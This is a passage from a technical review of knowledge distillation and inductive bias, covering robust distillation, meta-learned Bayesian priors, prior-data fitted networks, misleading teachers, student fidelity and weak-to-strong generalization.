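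Goldblum and colleagues then disturbed the student's images but not the teacher's. For each image x, they found the disturbance δ that most increased the student's loss, and trained the student to give x + δ the same answer that the teacher gave x. With the first teacher, this raised the student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's. The teacher never classified a disturbed image during this training, so the claim about queries is more accurate if it refers to the inputs at which the student must reproduce an answer. The designers, not the teacher, supplied the assumption that the answer for x also holds for x + δ.

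Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, avoid disturbed images altogether. Their student has to match the teacher's answer to each image and also the teacher's input gradient, which is the rate at which its loss changes with each pixel. They add the penalty

μ · ‖gradient of student's loss − gradient of teacher's loss‖.

This penalty trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes in every direction, whereas tangent propagation penalizes any change in the output along a chosen direction.

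In the three-point example, a gradient can replace two of the training points. The sloping teacher gives (0, 0) a probability of 0.12 for "positive". The label there is negative, so the gradient of the teacher's loss is 0.12 times the teacher's weights, or (0.12, 0.24). A linear student that matches both the probability and the gradient must have b = −2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, which gives it the teacher's boundary.

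For neural networks the benefit is smaller but still large. Gradient matching raised a student's accuracy on disturbed images from 6.0% to 17.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 1.5% to 37.5% on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues also bound the difference between the teacher's and student's losses at a disturbed input. The bound grows with the gradient mismatch, both models' losses at the original input, and the curvature of those losses nearby. A gradient therefore gives information about all nearby inputs at once, but this information is reliable only where both models are close to linear. Computing the gradient also requires access to the teacher's parameters, which most users of commercial models do not have.

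### Robust teachers with poor students

Training the student on disturbed images does not guarantee success either. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, December 2025) compared several publicly available robust teachers for the same small student. All the teachers were wide convolutional networks, and the two numbers in each name give the depth and width. The test was AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is stronger than the test Goldblum and colleagues used, so the scores are not directly comparable.

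| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Training images where the student's disturbance also affects the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| 70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| 28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| 34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |

The most robust teacher produced a worse student than the least robust one. That student also did worse than one trained adversarially without a teacher, which scored 46.5%. The 28-10 network is the smallest of the four teachers and had the poorest student, which does not fit the common explanation that a small student cannot imitate a very large teacher.

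Lee and Chung trace the problem to the teachers' confident answers. A disturbance that makes the student misclassify an image often has little effect on the 94-16 or 28-10 teacher, which still gives the correct class a probability close to 1. Its soft label is then nearly a hard label and doesn't reduce noise as soft labels usually do. Late in training, the students of these two teachers lost 5 to 7 points of robust accuracy on new images, while the students of the other two lost 0.2 points or less. As a check, Lee and Chung mixed true labels into the answers of the 70-16 teacher. The student's answers depended more on the particular training sample as the share of true labels increased.

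The remedy weights each example by the entropy of the teacher's answer to the disturbed image, so uncertain answers count more. With the most robust teacher, the student reached 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method.

Invariance-weighted distillation does almost the opposite by favouring examples where the teacher's answer stays the same. The two methods address different problems. A stable answer is more likely to be reliable, but if it is also nearly certain, it adds little to the label the student already has.

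An uncertain answer may not be informative either. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) queried teachers on blends of two images, a kind of input absent from their training. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for another. If it behaved linearly, it would give "cat" 0.58 for a blend of 60% of the first image and 40% of the second. Medina and colleagues measured how far the real answers departed from such averages, and found that the teachers' confusion about blends dominated the signal, rather than their knowledge of how classes resemble one another.

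The students still became more accurate and much less overconfident than the baseline. They also behaved more linearly between training images than their teachers did, so they cannot have learned this linearity by imitation alone. A gain from querying a teacher on new inputs may therefore come partly from the inputs themselves. Separating the two effects requires a control student that trains on the same blends without a teacher.

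## Networks trained on tasks drawn from a prior

In ordinary distillation, the student has to infer a general preference from a teacher's answers at particular inputs. Researchers can convey the preference more directly by training the student on whole tasks drawn from a Bayesian prior. Each task consists of a hypothesis drawn from the prior, a small training sample that follows it, and some test examples. A network trained on thousands of such tasks should learn a new one from few examples, much as a Bayesian learner with the same prior would. Unlike the teacher-informed prior built from soft labels, this prior is specified before any network is trained. Researchers can therefore compare it with what the student has learned, though they disagree about whether the two match.

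### A program that generates languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) apply the idea to formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the language "one or more copies of AB" contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. An earlier Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi can learn many such rules from ten or fewer strings, but takes between a minute and a week for each language.

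The first step is to write the prior as a program that builds rules by combining a few basic operations at random. For example, the rule concat(A, plus(C), or(F, B)) produces an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B. Rules with fewer operations are more probable, so the prior favours simple languages. The repetition operation, plus, can also insert new copies in the middle of a string, which turns AB into AABB and then AAABBB. Another operation, synchrony, makes separate parts of a string match, as in ACCDACCD.

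The second step is to draw 25,000 languages from the program. Yang and Piantadosi's prior worked well for choosing between rules that fit the data, but it was unsuitable for this step because 94.4% of 10,000 languages drawn from it contained only one string. A network would learn little from practising on those, so McCoy and Griffiths chose different operations.

### Practising on 25,000 languages

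The third step uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017 to find starting weights from which a network learns quickly. The student is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and it learns to predict the next symbol in a string. Each round of practice uses one language:

1. Copy the current starting weights.
2. Train the copy on 1 to 20 batches of ten strings from the language.
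3. Measure the trained copy's loss on 1,000 test strings from the same language.
4. Discard the copy, and change the original starting weights in the direction that would have lowered this loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, each task is to match a number t, and one training step moves w halfway to t. If t is 2 in half of the tasks and 4 in the other half, the best starting value is w = 3, which leaves an error of 0.5 after one step in either task. Starting at 0 would leave an error of 1 or 2. The method chooses the starting value to reduce the error after training, so that value does not have to solve any task itself.

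McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary training on all 25,000 languages combined into one dataset, and it worked much less well.

### New languages and English

The test used the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which appeared in the network's practice set. The score combined the share of the network's 25 most probable strings that belonged to the language with the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produced. A separate network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score. The prior-trained network needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian model and learned each language in at most five minutes.

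McCoy and Griffiths removed one operation at a time from the program to check whether this benefit came from the intended prior. The network needed more examples to learn new languages that required repetition when its practice languages lacked it. Removing synchrony had a similar effect on languages that required both operations.

The English test used 8.6 million words that parents spoke to their children, far too much text for the Bayesian model. The practice languages had at most ten symbols and the English text had 17,096 different words, so the network's first and last layers had to be reset to random weights. The measure was perplexity, where a score of 20 means the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The prior-trained network scored 19.66, the independent network 19.75, and the best earlier network 19.69.

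This difference was consistent across 40 runs but tiny. It was larger with less text. In the preprint of the same paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that the greatest improvement was from 57.4 to 51.2, in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text. Their largest network improved from 23.4 to 22.7 when trained on half of the text.

They also tested grammar with pairs such as "The book on the chair is blue" and "The book was on the chair is blue", where the network should assign the ending a higher probability in the first sentence. The prior-trained network did slightly better than the independent network on all four sets of pairs. In one set, its advantage came entirely from sentences with repeated or nested phrases. Without those sentences, it scored 73.1% and the independent network scored 73.3%.

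Removing operations had less predictable effects on English. The network without repetition did worse on nested phrases, as expected, but so did the network without synchrony. McCoy and Griffiths had also expected synchrony to make a network more likely to predict a sentence it had just seen, but removing it made no difference. They conclude that the method transfers the intended bias reliably for tasks like those the network practiced on, and less predictably for others. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the paper, disputes that the simulations show rapid learning of English at all. The results for the full text partly support this criticism, since the independent network did almost as well.

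### Logical concepts

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used the same three steps for concepts such as "green or triangle". Their prior favours short logical formulas, and they trained the network on 10,000 concepts drawn from it. They then repeated a classic psychology experiment in which people see 9 of 16 possible objects, sorted into two categories, then classify all 16.

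The prior-trained network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 98% for the original Bayesian model. For one object that nobody had seen in training, people chose category A 82% of the time, and the network gave category A a probability of 0.84. An independent network gave category A a probability of 0.52 for every object, including the nine it had trained on. It had hardly begun to learn, so a control with longer training would have been more informative.

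In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), networks first learn from a Bayesian model and then train on the behaviour of adults. Differences between the final network and the Bayesian model can show where the Bayesian account of human learning is wrong.

### Prediction in a single pass

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns new tasks without changing its weights. Like the network that Ding and Akoglu trained on artificial tables, it takes a whole training sample as input and makes predictions for new inputs. *α-PFN* (2026) describes it as a transformer trained on datasets drawn from a chosen prior. MAML, by contrast, learns starting weights from its training tasks and still needs gradient descent for each new task.

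The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. To generate a table, its prior draws a random graph of causes and effects, fills the variables that have no causes with random values, and computes every other variable from its causes. It then chooses some variables as the inputs and one as the target. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million artificial datasets.

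The first version of TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), released in May, handles up to a million rows and was trained only on artificial data. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, it beat tuned combinations of the leading tree-based models in over 80% of comparisons. It also won 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon, which tunes a mixture of models for four hours and includes an earlier TabPFN.

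Developers can correct a PFN's weaknesses by changing its prior. An earlier version of TabPFN had trouble with rapidly oscillating functions, so Prior Labs added better examples of them to the artificial data, and TabPFN-3 predicts them well. Prior Labs also added tasks whose test rows lie outside the range of the training rows, to prepare the network for distribution shift. Users who need a faster model can use TabPFN-3 as an ordinary teacher and distil its predictions for one dataset into a small network or a set of decision trees.

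### Why practice leads to Bayesian predictions

Nobody gives a PFN the posterior as a target. It sees only artificial samples and the correct answers to test questions, and training minimizes

average of −log q(y | x, D),

where q(y | x, D) is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer y for a new input x after reading the sample D. The average runs over tasks from the prior.

Consider all the practice tasks in which the same D and x happen to occur. Different hypotheses may have produced them, so y will vary. Among these tasks, the hypothesis h occurs with frequency P(h | D), by the definition of conditional probability, as long as the choice of inputs does not depend on h. The answer y therefore occurs with frequency

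P(y | x, D) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) · P(h | D).

This is the posterior predictive distribution, the prediction a Bayesian makes by averaging over all hypotheses. The average loss on these tasks, like the cross-entropy between teacher and student, is a fixed entropy plus a divergence, here KL(P ‖ q). A network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if it makes the Bayesian prediction for every D and x that the prior can produce.

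The three-point example shows this by counting. Suppose the horizontal line is the true boundary in 8,000 practice tasks and the sloping line in 2,000, each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, and every task has the same three training points and the same test point, (3, 0). The three training labels are negative, negative and positive in 72.9% of tasks, which is 5,832 with the horizontal line and 1,458 with the sloping one. The label at (3, 0) is positive in 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, for a total of about 1,895 of the 7,290 tasks. The network's best answer is therefore 0.26, the same as Bayes' rule gives with priors of 0.8 and 0.2.

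If the sample also contains (3, 0) labelled "positive", the same count gives a probability of 0.65 that another label at that point would be positive. A trained PFN's prediction should rise from 0.26 to 0.65 simply because its input has changed.

The argument assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, but a real network only approaches it. Errors on samples that the prior rarely produces hardly affect the average loss, so the approximation may be poor there. A PFN can also match its prior perfectly and still do badly if the prior does not suit the data. *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls the prior the central modelling assumption, and *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about TabPFN's uncertainty estimates. More data may not solve the problem. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks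 for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the architecture alone does not guarantee that a PFN's predictions converge on the truth for tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### Is a starting point a prior?

The strongest criticism of McCoy and Griffiths is *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026). It points out that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, while MAML produces one set of starting weights. When the network learns a new language, it minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, and no term in the loss represents the prior.

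The missing term does not settle the question, because a PFN also lacks this term when it processes a new sample. The argument about practice also applies to MAML, which minimizes the loss on new strings from languages drawn from the prior. Its ideal result is again the posterior predictive distribution, but MAML may not be able to reach it in a few gradient steps from a single starting point.

In the model with one weight, the best start is 3 whether the targets are 2 and 4 or −7 and 13, so the start encodes the centre of the prior but not its width. The number of training steps can encode the width. Suppose the model is trained on a noisy measurement of the target t, and the prior is a bell curve centred on the start. The Bayesian estimate then lies a fraction s²/(s² + v²) of the way from the start to the measurement, where s² is the variance of the prior and v² that of the noise. One step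 covers half the distance, which is right if s² = v². Two steps cover three quarters, which is right if s² = 3v². After many steps, the prior has almost no effect.

Erin Grant and colleagues used a similar argument in 2018 to interpret MAML as estimating a prior. Well and colleagues object that the result assumes linear regression and bell-shaped priors, and that nothing in MAML makes the number of steps match the prior over languages. A network with several layers has more freedom than the model with one weight, because the starting weights in one layer affect how quickly the predictions change when another layer learns. Experiments are needed to determine whether MAML reproduces the prior in this way.

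In their first experiment, Well and colleagues took one of the published prior-trained networks and trained it on each of the 56 languages for 55 passes through the sample, whereas McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15. The loss on new strings rose as training continued, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in the sample. A Bayesian learner would not overfit in this way. However, the practice rounds had never lasted more than 20 steps, so MAML had not optimized the starting weights for such long training.

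In the second experiment, Well and colleagues kept the original training procedure but changed the measure. In the language AⁿBⁿ, every string has n As followed by n Bs, so predicting where a string ends requires counting. AⁿBⁿCⁿ adds n Cs after the Bs. They checked whether the network correctly predicted where the string ended for every n up to 1,000.

| Language | Training strings | Longest n in training | Largest n with the correct end | Original score |
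|---|---|---|---|---|
| AⁿBⁿ | 1,000 | 16 | 38 | 1.00 |
| AⁿBⁿ | 100,000 | 37 | 45 | 1.00 |
| AⁿBⁿCⁿ | 1,000 | 20 | 38 | 1.00 |
| AⁿBⁿCⁿ | 100,000 | 30 | 82 | 1.00 |

Yang and Piantadosi's model learned the exact rule for both languages, so it would be right for any n. The prior-trained network had not learned the rule, although it generalized to strings longer than any in its sample. It got a perfect score on the original measure because that measure covers only the 25 most frequent strings.

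Failures at n = 39 matter little for prediction, since only about one AⁿBⁿ string in five million is that long. But the network's probability-weighted loss was still 0.295 after 100,000 training strings, compared with the optimal 0.273. Very long strings have almost no weight in this average, so most of the gap must come from common ones. The network therefore approximates the Bayesian model less closely than the original scores suggest.

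### Counters instead of preferences

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer another explanation for the fast learning. On their account, practice leaves the network with mechanisms, such as a counter, that it can reuse for new languages. How often each language occurred in practice would matter little.

They tested this with the same type of LSTM and 5,000 practice languages of varying complexity. One group of networks trained more often on simple languages, and the other on complex ones. If a network learns the practice distribution as a prior, the second group should be biased toward complicated rules and generalize badly. Both groups learned new languages much better than networks without practice, with no clear difference between the two groups.

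Other networks practised on a single language, with its symbols reassigned at random in every round. Practice on one language that needs memory, such as AⁿBⁿCⁿ, helped with other languages at least as much as practice on all 5,000. A Bayesian whose prior allows only one kind of rule, by contrast, could never learn another kind. Practice on a language with a simpler rule, such as "any number of As", gave little or no consistent benefit. Goodale and colleagues also tried GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs but unable to count without limit, and practice did not help them.

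This is good evidence that a network can benefit from practice without absorbing the practice distribution, but weaker evidence about what the network acquires, because Goodale and colleagues did not look for a counter inside it. Their "complex" distribution also favoured only moderately complex languages, so the two groups may not have differed enough. The experiment in which McCoy and Griffiths removed operations does not establish what a network acquires either, because a network that never practises on repetition would lack both a preference for repetitive languages and the mechanism for handling them.

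McCoy and Griffiths commented on a draft of the criticism by Well and colleagues but do not appear to have published a formal reply. McCoy has since studied what the starting weights contain. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) used MAML on simple languages in which two numbers alternate, such as "5 42 5 42". Transformers with the resulting starting weights reproduced a new language perfectly after one training step, while transformers with random starting weights scored 0.06 out of 1 after five steps.

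They then added and subtracted the trained weights. Adding the weights for the languages [1, 5] and [2, 6] and subtracting those for [2, 5] produced a network for [1, 6], a language no network had been trained on. The average score across 100 such combinations was 1.00. Combinations that mixed networks from different MAML starts scored about zero. Networks that started from random or conventionally pretrained weights usually did worse than those from MAML, even after full training.

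A single starting point can therefore organize a family of hypotheses around it, which partly answers the objection that it is only one hypothesis. But Tenenbaum and McCoy leave open whether this organization causes the fast learning. They also did not test whether languages that appeared more often during practice become more probable afterwards, as they would under a Bayesian prior.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

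A decisive experiment would keep the mechanisms the same and change only the probabilities of the tasks. Suppose two networks practise on the same two languages, so both need the same mechanisms. In the first language, a string can have any number of As, and each extra A halves its probability. In the second, a string has one, two or three As with equal probability. One network sees the first language in 80% of its practice rounds, and the other sees it in 20%.

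Each network then learns from the strings A, AA and AAA, which fit both languages. Bayes' rule gives the first language a probability of 0.63 with the first prior and 0.10 with the second. A Bayesian learner would therefore expect a string of four or more As 7.8% of the time with the first prior and 1.2% with the second. If every string appeared twice in the sample, these figures would fall to 5.2% and 0.5%.

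If practice transfers the prior, the two networks should come close to these four numbers. If it transfers only mechanisms, both networks should make the same predictions. If they differ from each other by the wrong amount, the practice frequencies affect the student without giving it the prior. Training should last no longer than it did during practice, so that overfitting does not hide the effect. A PFN trained on the same tasks would be a useful control, since it could show whether any shortfall comes from the practice tasks or from having to learn by gradient descent.

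## Wrong teachers and students that do not follow

A teacher, like a prior, helps only if it roughly suits the task. A confident teacher can mislead its student no matter how long training lasts. The student may also fail to match the teacher, which wastes a good teacher's knowledge but can protect the student from a bad teacher.

### Labels against a wrong teacher

Suppose that inputs at (3, 0) in the three-point example are positive 90% of the time, but a confident teacher gives "positive" a probability of only 0.05 there. The student can set its answer at this point freely and receives n true labels for it. If the teacher counts as 20 labels in total, the student's best answer is

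(0.9n + 20 · 0.05) / (n + 20).

In ordinary distillation with λ = 3, every true label comes with three fractional labels from the teacher. The best answer is then (0.9 + 3 · 0.05) / (1 + 3), or about 0.26, for any n.

| True labels at (3, 0) | Teacher worth 20 labels in total | Teacher worth 3 labels per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

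The student in the middle column switches to "positive" after 23 labels, and its answer approaches 0.9. The other student never switches, because the teacher's weight grows as fast as the evidence against the teacher. Setting λ to 20/n would make the second student identical to the first, and any constant λ below about 0.89 would at least give the right class.

Neither remedy works if all the labels lie elsewhere. With a million labels at the three original points and only the teacher's answer at (3, 0), this student still gives "positive" a probability of 0.05 there. Using Bayes' rule to choose between the horizontal and sloping lines doesn't help either, because both fit those million labels equally well. A teacher's errors therefore last longest on kinds of input missing from the labelled sample, such as the absent groups in the portrait and bird tests.

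### Trust that varies with the input

A teacher is rarely wrong everywhere, so a single λ is a compromise. Fang and colleagues treat a wrong teacher as a misspecified prior and recommend a weight that depends on the input:

loss = CE(true label, student) + λ(x) · KL(teacher ‖ student).

If λ(x) is 0.2 at (3, 0) and 3 elsewhere, the student's best answer at (3, 0) rises from 0.26 to 0.76, and the teacher keeps its full influence at the other points.

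The hard part is estimating λ(x). Several of the 2025 and 2026 methods described earlier in effect do this in different ways. Sun and colleagues lower the weight where the student's output stays far from the teacher's. Invariance-weighted distillation lowers it where the teacher's answer changes with the wording. The mixture prior for several teachers gives more weight to confident answers, while Lee and Chung give more weight to uncertain ones.

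Most of these rules would fail if the teacher were confidently and consistently wrong. Such a teacher would keep its full weight in the wording test and gain weight in the mixture. Lee and Chung's rule would reduce its weight, but would also reduce the weight of a teacher that was confidently right. The rule by Sun and colleagues can detect the error only where true labels move the student's predictions away from the teacher's.

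Another approach is to change how the loss measures disagreement. Týbl and Neumann (2026), in *REDistill*, replace the KL divergence with a power divergence from robust statistics, a field that studies estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. For a teacher's distribution p and a student's distribution q, it is

0.9 · Σₖ pₖ [(pₖ/qₖ)^(2/3) − 1].

They argue that this automatically reduces the influence of unreliable answers, without a separate estimate of λ(x). The formula does not clearly support that explanation. When the student's probability q for a class rises slightly, the KL divergence falls at the rate p/q, and the power divergence at the rate 0.6 · (p/q)^(5/3). If the teacher's probability p is ten times q, these rates are 10 and about 28. The new loss therefore pulls the student harder towards a class that the teacher strongly prefers, even if the teacher is wrong.

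The method does seem to work, whatever the reason. Týbl and Neumann tested 14 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, all with the same settings. The closest comparison is with an earlier method that also handles the true class separately from the others but keeps the KL divergence. The new loss gave a more accurate student than that method in 13 of the 14 pairs, with an average gain of about half a percentage point.

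No rule based on unlabelled data can always set the right weights. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students and squared error with an example of two teachers and two possible truths. Each teacher gives the same answers under both truths, and so does any student trained on those answers, but the best weights for the teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth and the reverse under the other. Only true labels can show which case applies. Few may be needed, because the number depends on how many questions about the teachers remain open, not on the size of the student.

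### Faults that pass to the student

A teacher can be more accurate than its student on average and still make the student less fair. Ojha and colleagues showed this by training models to classify gender on FairFace, a dataset of faces from seven racial groups. They chose the student's training images so that a student trained without the teacher was about equally accurate for every group. The teacher had the same architecture but was trained on a different selection of images. It was more accurate overall but relatively inaccurate for one group.

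Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but that group gained less than the others. Checking the student's own training pictures would not have revealed the problem, since training on them without the teacher had produced a fair model. Distillation widened the gap between groups but did not necessarily increase errors for any of them, so how serious the harm is depends on what the model is used for.

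A student can also inherit weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Ojha and colleagues built the altered photographs described earlier using the teacher's gradients, which require access to its parameters. The alterations changed the teacher's answer for about 85% of 5,000 test photographs, and only those photographs were tested on the students. They fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48–52% of the time, although no student had access to the teacher's parameters.

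The earlier control, which used photographs altered to fool an unrelated network, suggests that students inherit this weakness from their own teacher. The control used a different pair of networks from the one behind the percentages above, but the control's pair had also shown the effect when the photographs were altered to fool its own teacher. Most of the risk exists without distillation, which added 4 to 8 percentage points to a rate of 44 percent.

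*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* planted an error in its teacher, a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one letter at a time, by training it on a copy in which every "the" had been changed to "tha". The table shows how often each model completed "th" as "the" and as "tha".

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control without this teacher | 106 | 665 |
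| Student, teacher's weight one ninth of the labels' | 106 | 676 |
| Student, equal weights | 199 | 583 |
| Student, teacher's weight nine times the labels' | 436 | 344 |

The control's 106 cases probably include the start of words such as "that". The student did not copy the planted error at the lowest weight and copied it almost completely at the highest, as the formula for combining labels and teacher predicts.

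### Students that could match their teacher

Students often do not copy their teachers closely, though these results might suggest that they do. Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured it mainly by agreement, the share of inputs for which both models choose the same class. Their students learned from the teacher's answers instead of true labels.

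Stanton and colleagues found that distillation worked as expected in an easy case. They trained a small digit classifier on 200 images, then used its answers on a far larger set to train a student of the same architecture. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test digits. But when both were larger networks classifying CIFAR-100 images, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added many artificial images to the student's training data.

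Even these figures overstate how much the student learned from its teacher, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on the answers of a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

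Lack of capacity cannot explain the low fidelity, since the teacher and student had the same architecture. The problem also appeared with another type of image network, with ImageNet photographs and with film reviews. The two main remaining explanations were that the student was trained on too few of the right inputs, or that training failed to find parameters that matched the teacher.

More varied inputs helped only a little. With a teacher made of five networks, the best augmentation raised agreement to 86%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops. Pictures that the teacher had not trained on did no better.

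Training was the larger problem. With a smaller network, teacher and student agreed on only 79% of the student's own training pictures after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, because the student could have had the same parameters as the teacher. Stanton and colleagues started students from a mixture of the teacher's parameters and random ones. Training ended at a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but at 37.5% the student reached nearly 100% agreement.

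Giving students the teacher's initial parameters made no difference to agreement, although a shared start was decisive for the digit classifiers that learned from meaningless outputs. The theorem behind the digit-classifier result covers only one small training step, while the students here trained for hundreds of passes.

A student can also match its teacher in training for the wrong reasons. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing from a matching class, and added a box of random pixels whose position also revealed the class. When both teacher and student had access to the box, ordinary distillation mainly taught the student to use the box, which was the simplest clue.

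A student could even learn a clue that its teacher had not learned. If the clothing and the box went together in the student's training data, a teacher that relied on the box gave correct answers, and the student could learn to produce them from the clothing. Matching the teacher's gradients or internal features often brought the two models closer, but neither method transferred every clue.

### Soft labels without a teacher

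Low fidelity raises the question of whether a student's gains come from its teacher. *A Functional Perspective*, first published in October 2025, addressed this with two controls. The first was an independent student with the same starting weights as the teacher but a different order of training examples. The second, called "random control distillation", kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's answer with equal probabilities for all classes. This target is not random, and the method is equivalent to label smoothing.

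The study covers more than 4,000 models trained on images, sounds and text. The table gives results from one teacher per task, with the best weight for each measure. The teacher and student have the same architecture in the first four rows, but in the last row, the student is smaller.

| Task | Disagreement with teacher, independent | Disagreement with teacher, distilled | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, equal probabilities | Accuracy, distilled |
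|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ordinary teacher | 15.3% | 15.1% | 60.5% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained with augmentation | 19.6% | 13.6% | 64.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Shakespeare's text | 24.6% | 18.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet | 26.4% | 23.5% | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |

In the first three rows, equal probabilities gave the most accurate student, so the gains from distillation there do not require information from the teacher. In the last two rows, the teacher provided a benefit that softening alone did not. Zhang and Sabuncu found this benefit in all their experiments, so whether it appears probably depends on the task and on how the teacher was trained.

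The ordinary teacher in the first row was right on 99.98% of its training pictures, with a very low loss, so its soft labels were almost hard labels. Its student saw nearly the same targets as an independent student and had little else to learn from, which explains the result. Raising the temperature might have revealed more of this teacher's knowledge, but the study tested temperature on the Shakespeare and ImageNet teachers instead, where higher temperatures reduced transfer.

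When transfer did occur, students' agreement with the teacher rose most on the teacher's mistakes. In the Shakespeare test, it rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. Larger students also copied more mistakes. As the student's width grew from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the gain in agreement became about 2.4 times as large on the teacher's correct answers and more than 5 times as large on its wrong ones.

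Most of this asymmetry could arise even if mistakes are no easier to transfer than correct answers, because an independent student already learns most of its teacher's correct answers from the labels. The TinyImageNet teacher trained with augmentation was right on 64% of test pictures. If the independent student agreed with 93% of its correct answers and 58% of its wrong ones, their total disagreement would be the 19.6% in the table. If distillation then removed 30% of the disagreement in each group, agreement would rise by 2 points on correct answers and 13 on wrong ones, and total disagreement would fall to 13.7%. The study found 13.6%, with a rise of about 12 points on wrong answers. The student still ends up with more of its teacher's errors, even if transfer is equal.

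### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Students of colour-trained teachers became much less sensitive to colour, and students trained only on grey digits learned to recognise coloured ones. Differences in the inputs tested partly explain why these results seem to conflict with the low fidelity that Stanton and colleagues found. In the tests by Ojha and colleagues, distillation hardly raised students' agreement with their teachers on ordinary photographs, where it was already high, whereas unfamiliar inputs leave more room for a teacher's influence to show.

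The teachers also differed in what they could add. The colour-trained teacher and the teacher for coloured digits had learned from changes or styles absent from their students' training data. In most experiments by Stanton and colleagues and in *A Functional Perspective*, the teacher had the same data and architecture as the student, so it could add little beyond a change in inductive bias.

Finally, transfer can be large but incomplete. The student of the colour-trained teacher closed about half of the gap in colour invariance. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of whether a particular property has passed to the student, because a student can classify one picture in five differently from its teacher and still share its colour invariance.

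### Strong students of weak teachers

If the teacher is worse than the student could be, low fidelity becomes an advantage. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a model of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on true labels for a task and used its answers to train a much larger one. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

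(student − teacher) / (large model with true labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

The students, from the GPT-4 family, almost always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was not far behind, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

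The large models had probably learned much of what they needed from pretraining on a huge amount of text, so the teacher's labels only had to indicate which of their abilities the task required. In Bayesian terms, the student's own prior was better than the teacher's. On language tasks, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy those mistakes.

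Longer training can undo this advantage. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the ChatGPT task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on this task and 15 on the language tasks. But Burns and colleagues needed true labels to find the peak, so this is not a usable method.

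They had more success with an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradict the teacher. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When teacher and student were close in ability, it helped little or hurt slightly. The term strengthens the student's own bias, so it should help only when that bias is better than the teacher's.

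### Which mistakes a student corrects

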